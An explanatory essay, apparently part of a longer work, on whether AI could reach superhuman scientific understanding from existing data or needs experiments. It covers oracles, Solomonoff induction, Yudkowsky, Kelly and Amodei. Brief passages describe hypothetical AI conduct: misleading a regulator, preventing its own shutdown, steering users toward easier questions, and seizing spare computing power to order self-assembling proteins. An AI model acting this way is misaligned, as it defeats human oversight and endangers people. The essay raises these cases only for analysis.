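# Whether superhuman scientific understanding requires experiments and action in the world

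## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Scientists learn about the world by observing it and by changing it. Astronomers observe stars they cannot touch, chemists mix substances to see what happens, and most fields do some of both. AI has given practical importance to an old question about how much a learner could understand without changing anything. Could an AI system that only receives data and answers questions come to understand the world better than the best human scientists, or does discovery at that level require choosing what to observe, intervening and running experiments?

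Suppose engineers build a very capable AI and give it every existing scientific paper and dataset, including clinical trials, genome sequences, hospital records, telescope images and particle collider data. It only answers people's questions, and nobody gives it more papers or data afterwards. Could it understand Alzheimer's disease or the physics of black holes better than any human does?

A library like this one is an example of given data, meaning a fixed body of data that the learner did not choose and cannot add to. Individual scientists are in much the same position for most of what they know, since no immunologist has repeated more than a small fraction of the experiments in the textbooks. But the scientific community as a whole keeps producing new results. So "better than the best human scientists" could mean better than today's researchers, who work from the same record as the system,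 or better than the researchers of fifteen years from now, who will have fifteen more years of experiments to draw on. The second standard is harder, and a system might meet only the first.

### Why the answer matters for safety

An agent is a system that selects actions in the world to bring about outcomes. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents that are very capable and have the wrong goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness. Their example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three.

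If that is right, and if superhuman understanding needs no action, then a developer could build the intelligence and leave out most of the rest. People would get advances in medicine and physics without giving a powerful system the means to act. If understanding does need experiments, that option is more limited, because anyone who wants the discoveries has a reason to give the system a laboratory, a budget and some freedom to decide how to use them.

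An AI system restricted to answering questions, which takes no other action in the world, is usually called an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

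In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a similar idea, "tool" AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an early AI-safety organisation. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent can run the same calculation of which action would maximise some quantity given an existing dataset, but the tool summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because writers on oracles usually pictured a system with goals of its own, either shut in a box or carefully designed to be helpful, whereas a tool would have no goals. Both are oracles in the sense used here, because both only answer questions, whether or not they have goals.

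Restricting an AI system to answering questions is a weak restriction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, accepts that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent. But it points out that a question-answering system, or oracle, is still a limited kind of agent if the world persists from one question to the next, because its answers are actions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that influencing the world is an oracle's purpose, since people consult it in order to act on its answers. This influence becomes a problem when an answer changes the event it predicts. For example, a trusted forecast of a bank run can cause the run, and a trusted forecast of calm can keep depositors calm. Either forecast would then prove accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine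 which one the system gives.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also questions why a system that capable would stay contained. These objections concern the safety of oracles, and someone could accept all of them and still believe that an oracle would understand disease better than any doctor.

### What "needing to experiment" can mean

Hospital files on a new drug for high blood pressure show which patients took it and how they fared. Such files are observational data, which are records of a system that nobody deliberately changed in order to study it. Doctors did change something when they prescribed the drug, but they did so to treat people, and they picked patients who seemed to need it or seemed likely to tolerate it. The patients on the drug therefore differed from the others before treatment began. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug by lot. The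 results are interventional data, which are records of what happened after someone set a variable, here whether a patient gets the drug, to a chosen value.

A separate distinction is between passive learning, in which the learner has no part in selecting the data, and active learning, in which the learner uses earlier results to choose what to observe or ask next.

Whether learning is active or passive is a separate question from whether the data come from intervention or observation. An astronomer who notices a faint flicker and turns the telescope back to it is learning actively from observational data, since nobody did anything to the star. A student who reads the report of a finished trial is learning passively from interventional data. So is the AI with the complete library, because the library is full of experiments that the AI did not run.

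The claim that a learner needs to experiment can therefore mean several different things. A trial of the blood-pressure drug shows how four of them differ.

The claim that superhuman scientific understanding requires experiments can mean that the data must include interventions. Suppose an AI receives the complete file from a clinical trial that ended in 2015, with every patient's dose and outcome. The AI benefits from interventions that other people made, though it had no say over the doses or the patients.

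It can mean that the learner must choose which data to get next. Suppose the trial is still running. Each month the AI receives the latest results, and the doctors ask it which dose the next fifty patients should get. Low doses have done nothing and high doses have made people faint, so it recommends a dose in between. The doctors decide whether to follow the recommendation, and they hand out the pills. Karnofsky allowed for this arrangement. He wrote that a tool takes its dataset as fixed but can report what further data to collect, and why, where more would help. An oracle can therefore be an active learner if people act on its suggestions and report back. The AI in the opening example can't be one, because nothing can be added to its library, so a conclusion about that example may not apply to oracles in general.

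It can also mean that the learner must carry out the experiment itself. The hospital connects a program to its infusion pumps. For each patient the program draws a random number, sets the pump to the matching dose and logs the blood pressure. This is action in the world, with real consequences for the people attached to the pumps. Yet nothing in the program favours one result over another, and it would run through the same steps whether the drug worked or not. (If the protocol fixes every dose in advance, the program does not choose its data either.)

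Or it can mean that the learner must have goals in the world. For example, a system might direct all its actions toward getting the drug approved. Running the trial would serve that aim, but so would enrolling only the healthiest patients, misleading the regulator, or preventing a shutdown before the decision. Proponents of oracles hope to avoid this kind of system, and the other three arrangements do not require it.

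Proposals for AI in the laboratory differ in how many of these pieces they combine. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides research into specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically carrying out experiments and interpreting the results. It recommends AI as a collaborator, with at least one of those tasks left to people. *Embodied Science* (2026) instead describes a single persistent system that reasons about the science, reads the instruments, acts in the laboratory and manages its goals over long periods. Evidence that interventional data are valuable, or even indispensable, would not by itself favour a single system, since people can supply such data, as the doctors in the example do.

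The pieces may be harder to separate in practice. A learner that chooses its own experiments needs a standard for choosing them, and an obvious one is how much it expects to learn. Genewein and colleagues describe a "knowledge-seeking" agent that uses this standard, taking whatever action it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Its goal concerns its own knowledge, but it pursues that goal by acting on the world. They also warn that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer its users towards easier questions.

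Whether a system that chooses data develops goals also depends on how it is trained. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would let a predictor take in the results of searches and simulations as information. They concede that training the predictor on the downstream effects of its own outputs would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals. The blood-pressure example shows that choosing data does not logically require goals. Whether a trained system that chooses data will stay free of them is an engineering question, and the answer is much less certain.

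### What "understanding" can mean

The least demanding kind of understanding is the ability to predict what will be observed if nobody interferes. A statistical model can forecast which patients will return to hospital within a month, even when nobody using it can explain why. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without a theory of gravity.

Predicting the effects of interventions requires more than accurate forecasting. Suppose doctors reserve a certain drug for their sickest patients. People who take it will then die more often than people who don't, and a model trained on the hospital's records will correctly forecast that a patient on the drug is in danger. But taking the patient off the drug because of this forecast might kill them. The forecast is accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing the drug in the same way, but it doesn't show what would happen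 if they changed.

In its most ambitious sense, understanding means explaining many different phenomena with a few general laws, including phenomena nobody had in mind when the laws were first written down. Newton's law of gravitation explains the falling apple, the tides and the orbit of the moon. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can discover new scientific insights, rests on the similar idea that a good mechanism predicts the experimental data and also helps people make sense of a broader range of related phenomena. It is possible to solve a problem correctly without any such insight.

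The answer for the AI with the library may well differ across the three. A large enough record of similar cases could be sufficient for plain prediction. A purely observational record can fail to settle the effects of interventions however long it grows, though an AI whose library also holds thousands of trials is much better placed. The search for general laws may be limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of data. In a passage that Genewein and colleagues quote, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes testing this by asking whether an AI with the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. His answer, in 2025, was that the systems of the day could not. Disease looks like a different sort of problem from gravity, because it depends on an enormous number of particular facts about cells and molecules, and if nobody has measured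 one of those facts, reasoning may not be able to supply it.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that science aims at understanding held by humans, because a society needs it to explain events, predict them and debate what is true. On this view, science would fail in its aim if only an AI had understanding. This is a position about the purpose of science, and an AI could still have the three abilities. People can check an AI's prediction, or the outcome of a treatment it recommends, without being able to follow its reasoning.

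### Four views

One view is that existing data are enough, because papers and datasets contain far more than people have extracted and a sufficiently good reasoner could work out the rest. The opposing view is that discovery has to wait for experiments, because decisive physical tests are slow, expensive and hard to get access to. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) applies this constraint to superintelligent systems too. A third view is that agents learn better than passive systems because they can act to get the most useful data, as Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A fourth is that an oracle can propose and interpret experiments while people or separate machines carry them out, which is the hope behind the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

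## The view that existing data are enough for a sufficiently good reasoner

The case that existing data are enough usually starts from how little people learn from the data they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world like ours, except that the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, a single star becomes 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the changes, in order, form a string of binary digits (bits). The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

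The string almost repeats every 32 bits, and again every 16,384, so people conclude that it describes a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with four small numbers in each cell. After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid might be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it might be one step of a cellular automaton, which is a grid whose cells all change together by a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits a picture of the same objects after a small movement and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton, so the scientists accept the picture theory. The third grid shows how the motion changes over time, and they have to make major revisions to their physics. The fifth grid looks almost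 exactly as they predicted.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders of the message stand for its much slower developers. Yudkowsky's moral is that not even Einstein came close to using sensory evidence efficiently. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, that watches through a webcam and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. He wrote that three frames of a falling apple would be enough for it to "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis", and that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. The AI would then be considering Einstein's theory of gravity, but Yudkowsky allowed that it might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely, and he did not say that three frames would establish Einstein's theory.

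People in the story only observe the stars, so their early learning is all passive. But even after ten years of thought, a planet full of geniuses can't decide between its two theories until the second grid arrives. When people later get onto the aliens' internet, they read physics papers that report the aliens' experiments. So the story makes a better case for the AI with the complete library than for the AI with the webcam.

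### Counting evidence in bits

The arithmetic behind the story is that of a guessing game. One player thinks of a whole number between one and a billion, and another asks yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. Thirty answers are enough to find the number, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. In the same way, thirty bits of evidence can single out one hypothesis in a billion.

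In a number-guessing game, a player can expect each yes-or-no answer to eliminate at most half of the remaining numbers. Asking "Is it seven?" will very occasionally eliminate every other number, but will nearly always eliminate only seven. Yudkowsky adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

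These last two limits matter a great deal for a webcam. An ordinary colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. Two pixels contain 48 bits, enough in the guessing game to pick out one possibility in 280 trillion. But neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, and they mostly record the colour of the apple and the light in the room. The number of bits in an image is only an upper bound on what it could reveal about gravity.

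In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that scientists need most of their evidence just to find a hypothesis worth testing. If 100 million theories are equally likely at the start, raising the right one to even odds takes about 27 bits of evidence, and reaching odds of a thousand to one takes only ten more. A test that a wrong theory passes one time in a million provides about 20 bits, so about a hundred wrong theories would still pass it.

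The essay's title refers to Einstein's reply in 1919 when a journalist asked what he would do if Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends him, arguing that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to pick those equations out of so many candidates, and that it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to notice the theory but too little to be confident in it.

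The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. This weakens the defence of Einstein's confidence, but luck can replace only some of the evidence. If a thousand physicists each back a different theory at random, their number makes up for about ten of the 27 bits, and the other 17 still have to come from evidence.

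Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), pointing out that scientists must choose which ideas to test before they run a decisive experiment. His example is a scientist who finds a strong mathematical regularity in the results of earlier experiments. If choosing these ideas requires most of the evidence, and that evidence is already published, then a much better reasoner could do a large part of the work of discovery by reading.

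### Solomonoff's bound

Yudkowsky cites Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, as the theoretical limit on what anyone could learn from data. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards the programs whose output disagrees with them and predicts the next bit by combining the outputs of the rest in proportion to their weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the method as a union of two old principles, keeping every explanation that fits the facts and giving more credence to the simpler ones. An equivalent version uses programs that compute probabilities, so it covers processes that involve chance.

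In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error of such a predictor. Let qₜ be the true probability that bit number t is a 1, given all the earlier bits, and let pₜ be the probability that the predictor gives. Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result as follows:

Σₜ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The sum runs over all the bits that will ever arrive. E stands for the average over the sequences that the true process could produce, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. (A more careful statement adds a constant that depends on the programming language.)

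The proof uses the same arithmetic as the guessing game. The true process is one of the hypotheses, and its starting weight is about 2^−K. The predictor therefore gives any sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability, so its total disadvantage against someone who knew the true process is at most K bits, or K × ln 2 in natural logarithms. At each step the squared error is at most half the expected disadvantage, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

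Suppose K is 10,000, so the program fits in 1,250 bytes, about the size of a long paragraph of text. The total squared error is then at most 3,466, however long the data continue. On average, the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 350,000 bits, and by 0.5 or more on at most about 14,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a matching figure for sequences without any randomness: the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the program's length in bits. At thirty frames a second, the webcam delivers a billion bits in less than five seconds, and the typical error averaged over those bits would be about 0.002.

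A value of 10,000 bits is not absurd for the laws of physics. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes if written naively, and perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, at its shortest. If the laws of nature are that short and a webcam provides hundreds of millions of bits a second, it is understandable to think that scientists already have enough data.

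The bound is a proven theorem, but it implies less than this comparison suggests, partly because nobody can run the method. It requires a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next bit, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate the correct weights from below, but it can never determine how close it is. Any real system has to use shortcuts to search a tiny part of the space of programs, and the theorem does not cover those shortcuts.

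The bound also limits the total number of mistakes, but not when they happen. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the theory gives only a very weak guarantee about any particular prediction in a complex sequence. If a webcam is moved to an observatory after ten years in a kitchen, the predictor may make a large share of its mistakes on the first night there.

The bound also does not cover questions about anything outside the data stream. Suppose two theories agree on everything the kitchen webcam will ever record but disagree about black holes. The data will never change their relative weights, so the predictor could give nearly all its weight to the wrong theory and still predict the recordings perfectly. The bound does not cover the effects of interventions either, because it applies only to what the stream will show next if nobody intervenes.

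### What three frames of an apple contain

In the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence would think Newtonian gravity very likely after three frames of a falling apple, and would give relativity a decently high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The relativity claim is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. The essay also mentions a weaker reading, that the AI would merely come up with the equations, but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

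Titotal grants that the AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edges, and some marks vanish at one side while new ones appear at the other. From this the AI could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame lets the AI detect acceleration, because it can compare the apple's speed over two intervals. After that, the value of each new frame falls quickly. Once the AI is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, a twenty-first frame adds very little.

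Observing a constant acceleration is far from enough to infer Newton's law of gravity, which states that all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometre. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Titotal argues that the video looks like evidence against Newton's law to someone who has never heard of the earth.

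Many simpler laws fit the frames just as well. Things might accelerate downwards, the ground might pull on objects with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. Even an AI that concluded that masses attract each other would have no reason to choose a force that weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple's distance from the centre of the earth hardly changes as it falls.

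General relativity would be even harder to infer from a falling apple, because near the earth's surface its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers found the difference in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which took many decades of precise observation, and in the bending of starlight that passed close to the sun during an eclipse.

More thinking doesn't help choose between two theories that predict the frames equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the data under the first theory divided by their probability under the second. If both theories give the frames the same probability, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. A superintelligence can work out each theory's predictions more accurately than a person can, but if those predictions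 are the same, it still can't use the frames to tell the theories apart.

Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world they show.

### Simplicity and the cost of describing the camera

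Since the frames can't separate the theories, the choice between them depends on their odds before the first frame, and several of Yudkowsky's defenders focused on those odds. In the discussion on LessWrong, one argued that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory for a mind to which curved geometry is as familiar as flat geometry is to us. Einstein's central equation fits on one line, and although it is very hard to solve on a computer, that doesn't make the law itself less simple. The same commenter added that in quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, something close to relativity follows almost automatically once gravity has its own particle.

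This is a good argument about someone in Einstein's position. He already had Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism and strong evidence that light always travels at the same speed. Relativity is a natural next step from there, but an AI with three pictures of an apple has neither the theory nor the evidence. Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that changing the language alters the error bound only by a constant, which stops mattering over an endless stream of data. With only three frames, that constant could decide the result.

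Other defenders looked for more information in the picture. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader spent five minutes listing what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air, the composition of the rock, the design of the camera and the colours its makers can see. Another objected that the video might be too low in resolution to measure air resistance, and that a colour camera reduces the spectrum of light to three numbers. Another argument is that a purely Newtonian world could not produce apples, grass or anyone to build a camera, so an AI able to simulate every simple set of laws might favour the real ones because they lead to life. Yudkowsky describes such a search as the theoretical limit and says it assumes infinite computing power. The AI would also have to consider titotal's example of computer graphics, where a simulated apple can exist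 under any laws the programmer chooses.

One objection in the discussion concerned what the commenters called bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to what one particular camera records. To explain the frames by Newton's gravity, a reasoner must also suppose that there is a camera, that it is on a planet the size of the earth, and that the planet has apples. Describing all this takes many more bits than describing the laws. Solomonoff induction penalises the length of the whole program, not just the part that describes physics, so the commenter expected it to accept laws more complicated than Newton's if they came with simpler bridge rules. For three frames, the shortest program may well be a small graphics routine that draws a shaded red ball and moves it down the screen.

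Hutter had already formalized the idea. In his account, a complete theory has one program that generates the universe and another that extracts what a given observer sees, and the best theory is the one whose two programs have the shortest total length. By his estimates, locating the observer takes few bits. Picking out the sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the earth among eight planets takes 3, and one person among seven billion takes 33. But these figures only cover locating a person within a universe that the first program has already generated in full, including its people. They leave out the chance events that the laws do not determine and the workings of the observer's eye or camera. No physical computer could run the first program, so a real reasoner would have to describe the camera and the kitchen more directly.

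One defender replied that the laws and the bridge rules together might fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video could be enough to find them. The strength of Solomonoff's bound depends heavily on such estimates. With K at 10,000, it limits the total squared error to 3,466, which is an extremely strong guarantee for three frames. If the full description takes one megabyte, K is 8 million and the limit rises to about 2.8 million. Three uncompressed frames contain 22 million bits, so if there is no randomness in the stream, a predictor that gave even odds on every bit would have a total squared error of 5.5 million. For three frames, the theorem then guarantees only that the ideal reasoner's error will be at most about half that.

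### Which version of the claim survives

The literal claim in the sentence about the apple is defensible but weak. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner has every computable theory, including relativity, under consideration before it sees any frame. If "under consideration" instead means being one of a handful of favourites, the three frames don't help relativity become one, and the claim rests entirely on an unproven guess about which laws are simplest. The stronger claim, that the frames would lead a good enough reasoner to relativity, is wrong for the reasons titotal gives.

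The general point about efficiency is much stronger. The extra length of bridge rules matters less as the record becomes more varied, because one description of the laws can then cover many phenomena. Hutter illustrates this with the planets. A theory with the sun at the centre needs an extra rule to convert its orbits into what people see from the earth. That rule isn't worth its length for a single observation, but it is well worth it for all the astronomical tables available in 1600.

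An AI with the complete library has a record of this richer kind, and titotal readily accepts that no real system would be as starved of data as the one in the thought experiment. The history of relativity itself favours the library. By the 1880s astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, and physicists had begun to measure the speed of light in different directions. Einstein made none of these measurements. He found the theory largely by thinking about results that other people had published, and a better reasoner with the same journals might have found it sooner. (Researchers have started to test a version of this with language models trained only on old texts.)

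Astronomers had to observe Mercury before anyone could use its orbit as evidence. The claim that existing data are enough is plausible for questions where the deciding observations have already been recorded, even if no one has recognized their importance. For other questions, a better reasoner can still work out which theories remain possible, as the people in Yudkowsky's story did while they waited for the second grid. Whether existing data are enough to understand Alzheimer's disease depends on what biologists have happened to measure, not on the total amount of data.

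## The view that discovery has to wait for experiments

A few months after *That Alien Message* appeared, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposite in *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out how to design proteins within hours, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a machine that can build more advanced machines.

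Kelly replied that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, which is almost exactly what the AI with the complete library would have to do. He argued that nobody has yet collected the data that would explain ageing, and that thinking can't supply it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still know "nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer model of the cell would run faster, but someone would have to check it against real cells, which would still take time.

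The scenario that Kelly attacked does include laboratory work, but it leaves out failed attempts. If the proteins don't assemble, the AI has to find out why, change the design, and wait for another delivery, and a hard project may need hundreds of such rounds.

Kelly supports the claim about time well. He gives much less support for the claim that the record lacks the necessary facts, and a later version of the essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, mostly repeats the same examples. The philosopher Ian Hacking had already given a better reason to expect gaps in the record.

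### Phenomena that experiments create

In *The creation of phenomena*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking argued that experimenters often create the phenomena that become central to a theory. He was disputing the usual picture, in which scientists find phenomena in nature and then explain them. He did not mean that experimenters create the basic contents of the world. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes his later clarification that he thought of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as created "in a pure state", but not of the electrons themselves. According to Martínez (2025), his favourite case came from *Leviathan and the Air Pump*. It was Robert Boyle's air pump of about 1660, which produced a vacuum when many scholars denied that one could exist.

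An archive compiled before 1911 would contain no observations of superconductivity. That year, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody could have come across the effect by accident, because the coldest natural place on the earth's surface is about 180 degrees warmer. It also couldn't have been produced much earlier, because no one had liquefied helium until the same laboratory did so in 1908.

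Some physicists expected the resistance of a very cold metal to fall smoothly to zero, some expected it to level off, and others expected it to rise as the electrons froze in place. An AI with every physics paper published by 1907 could have listed these possibilities and perhaps added a sudden drop. But it would have had no evidence that mercury's resistance would drop suddenly at that temperature. Even with the measurements, theorists did not find a satisfactory explanation until 1957, and they needed quantum mechanics to find it.

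However, a phenomenon can sometimes be predicted before anyone has created it. Martínez cites the laser as something that did not exist until people made it in a laboratory, but Einstein had described the process behind it in 1917, and physicists published a detailed proposal two years before anyone built a working laser in 1960. Similarly, Alvin Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Maxwell's equations implied low-frequency electromagnetic waves, now called radio waves, before anyone had detected them.

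An archive can imply a phenomenon that it doesn't record, if it contains the right laws and the reader can do the calculation. The physics literature lacked the laws behind superconductivity in 1907 but contained most of them by 1930, when a reasoner far better than any physicist might have predicted the effect without experiments on cold mercury. Hacking's argument is strongest where the known laws are wrong or incomplete, and weaker where the laws are known but the calculation is very hard.

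### What the published record leaves out

Djajadikerta describes a different kind of gap, which comes from what people thought worth writing down. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they were most common on low ground, where he believed bad air collected. Low-lying districts were also closer to the polluted Thames, but Farr had organised his records around air. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on those records could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst, but could not have derived the idea of a microorganism that spreads through water.

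The AI could have suspected the river, since low ground is usually near water, but the records would not have shown whether it was right. Anderl (2015) recounts in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science* how John Snow settled the question without an experiment. Two companies supplied most of London, one with water from upstream and the other with water from the part of the Thames that received the city's sewage. Farr's tables didn't show which company supplied the households, so Snow found out and compared the death rates of the two companies' customers. Finding the organism itself then took microscopes and culture dishes.

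Published papers also tend to omit how experiments go wrong. In 1879 Edwin Hall sent a current through a conductor in a magnetic field and detected a small voltage at right angles to both. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, a standard work of 1872 had described a similar experiment as showing that no such effect existed, and Hall's teacher, Henry Rowland, had failed to find it with almost the same arrangement. Hall succeeded with gold leaf, whose thinness makes the voltage easier to detect. A careful reader of the literature in 1878 would have had good reason to believe the effect did not exist.

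Some of the missing knowledge is skill. *The Role of Skill in Experimentation* (1988) discusses the Wassermann reaction, an early blood test for syphilis, drawing on the biologist Ludwik Fleck's work. Perfecting and repeating the test took laboratory skill that August Wassermann's reports did not convey. Fleck wrote that nobody could say exactly when the decisive improvement came or explain logically how it happened.

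This is a serious argument for connecting AI to laboratories. A system that proposes an experiment, observes the result and tries again would encounter the spoiled samples and badly adjusted instruments that journals rarely report. It would learn how procedures fail and how people fix them, and could use that knowledge to judge which published results to trust. But much of this information is missing from papers because laboratories don't record or publish it. If they logged every run with enough sensors, an AI that only reads could learn from the logs. It might still lack a technician's manual skill, but it would need that only to do the technician's job.

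The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about AI products. As Ajeya Cotra summarises it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, developers have to test a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions so that it can learn from its failures. They must wait for those data, and people may not want to be the test subjects. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 restatement of their position, adds that many limits on AI's power are outside the systems themselves. They write mainly about how quickly AI changes society, so their argument is better evidence about the pace of progress than about what an AI could understand.

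### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what would still limit it. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and science may likewise gain little from more intelligence when it lacks something else it needs.

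The first factor on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the last. This only delays the results.

A lack of data limits knowledge. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have proposed many ingenious theories but accelerators have produced too little evidence to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he says, the problem is more the quality of the data than the quantity. He once collected large amounts of data on proteins, but the data often didn't show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from.

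Intrinsic complexity also limits what an AI can know, and experiments don't remove that limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A scientist can know the laws of such a system perfectly and still be unable to predict its state a year ahead.

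Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, mostly cause delays. They limit knowledge when an experiment would be unethical and nothing else would answer the question. Amodei's last item, the laws of physics, mainly restricts what anyone can build or how fast. In a few cases it also restricts knowledge permanently. For example, as Anderl notes, light has had time to reach us from only part of the universe, so nobody can observe all of it.

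Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles, such as by replacing a slow animal test with a new test on cells. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things that they can't deduce. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, saw no way to be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair objection to the estimate of the pace, but it doesn't help with missing data, since avoiding one experiment usually means getting the same information from another source.

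Amodei also thinks that scientists who were better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of discoveries. His example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He says that biologists had known of it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But in 1987 researchers had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and did not know what they did. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others reported that they had searched existing databases and found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. They suggested that the sequences played a role in immunity. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and in 2012 other researchers showed that scientists could program the cutting enzyme. Someone better at connecting known facts might have had the idea about immunity sooner, but the editing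 tool depended on facts about the enzyme that researchers learned in the laboratory.

### Sciences that cannot experiment on their objects

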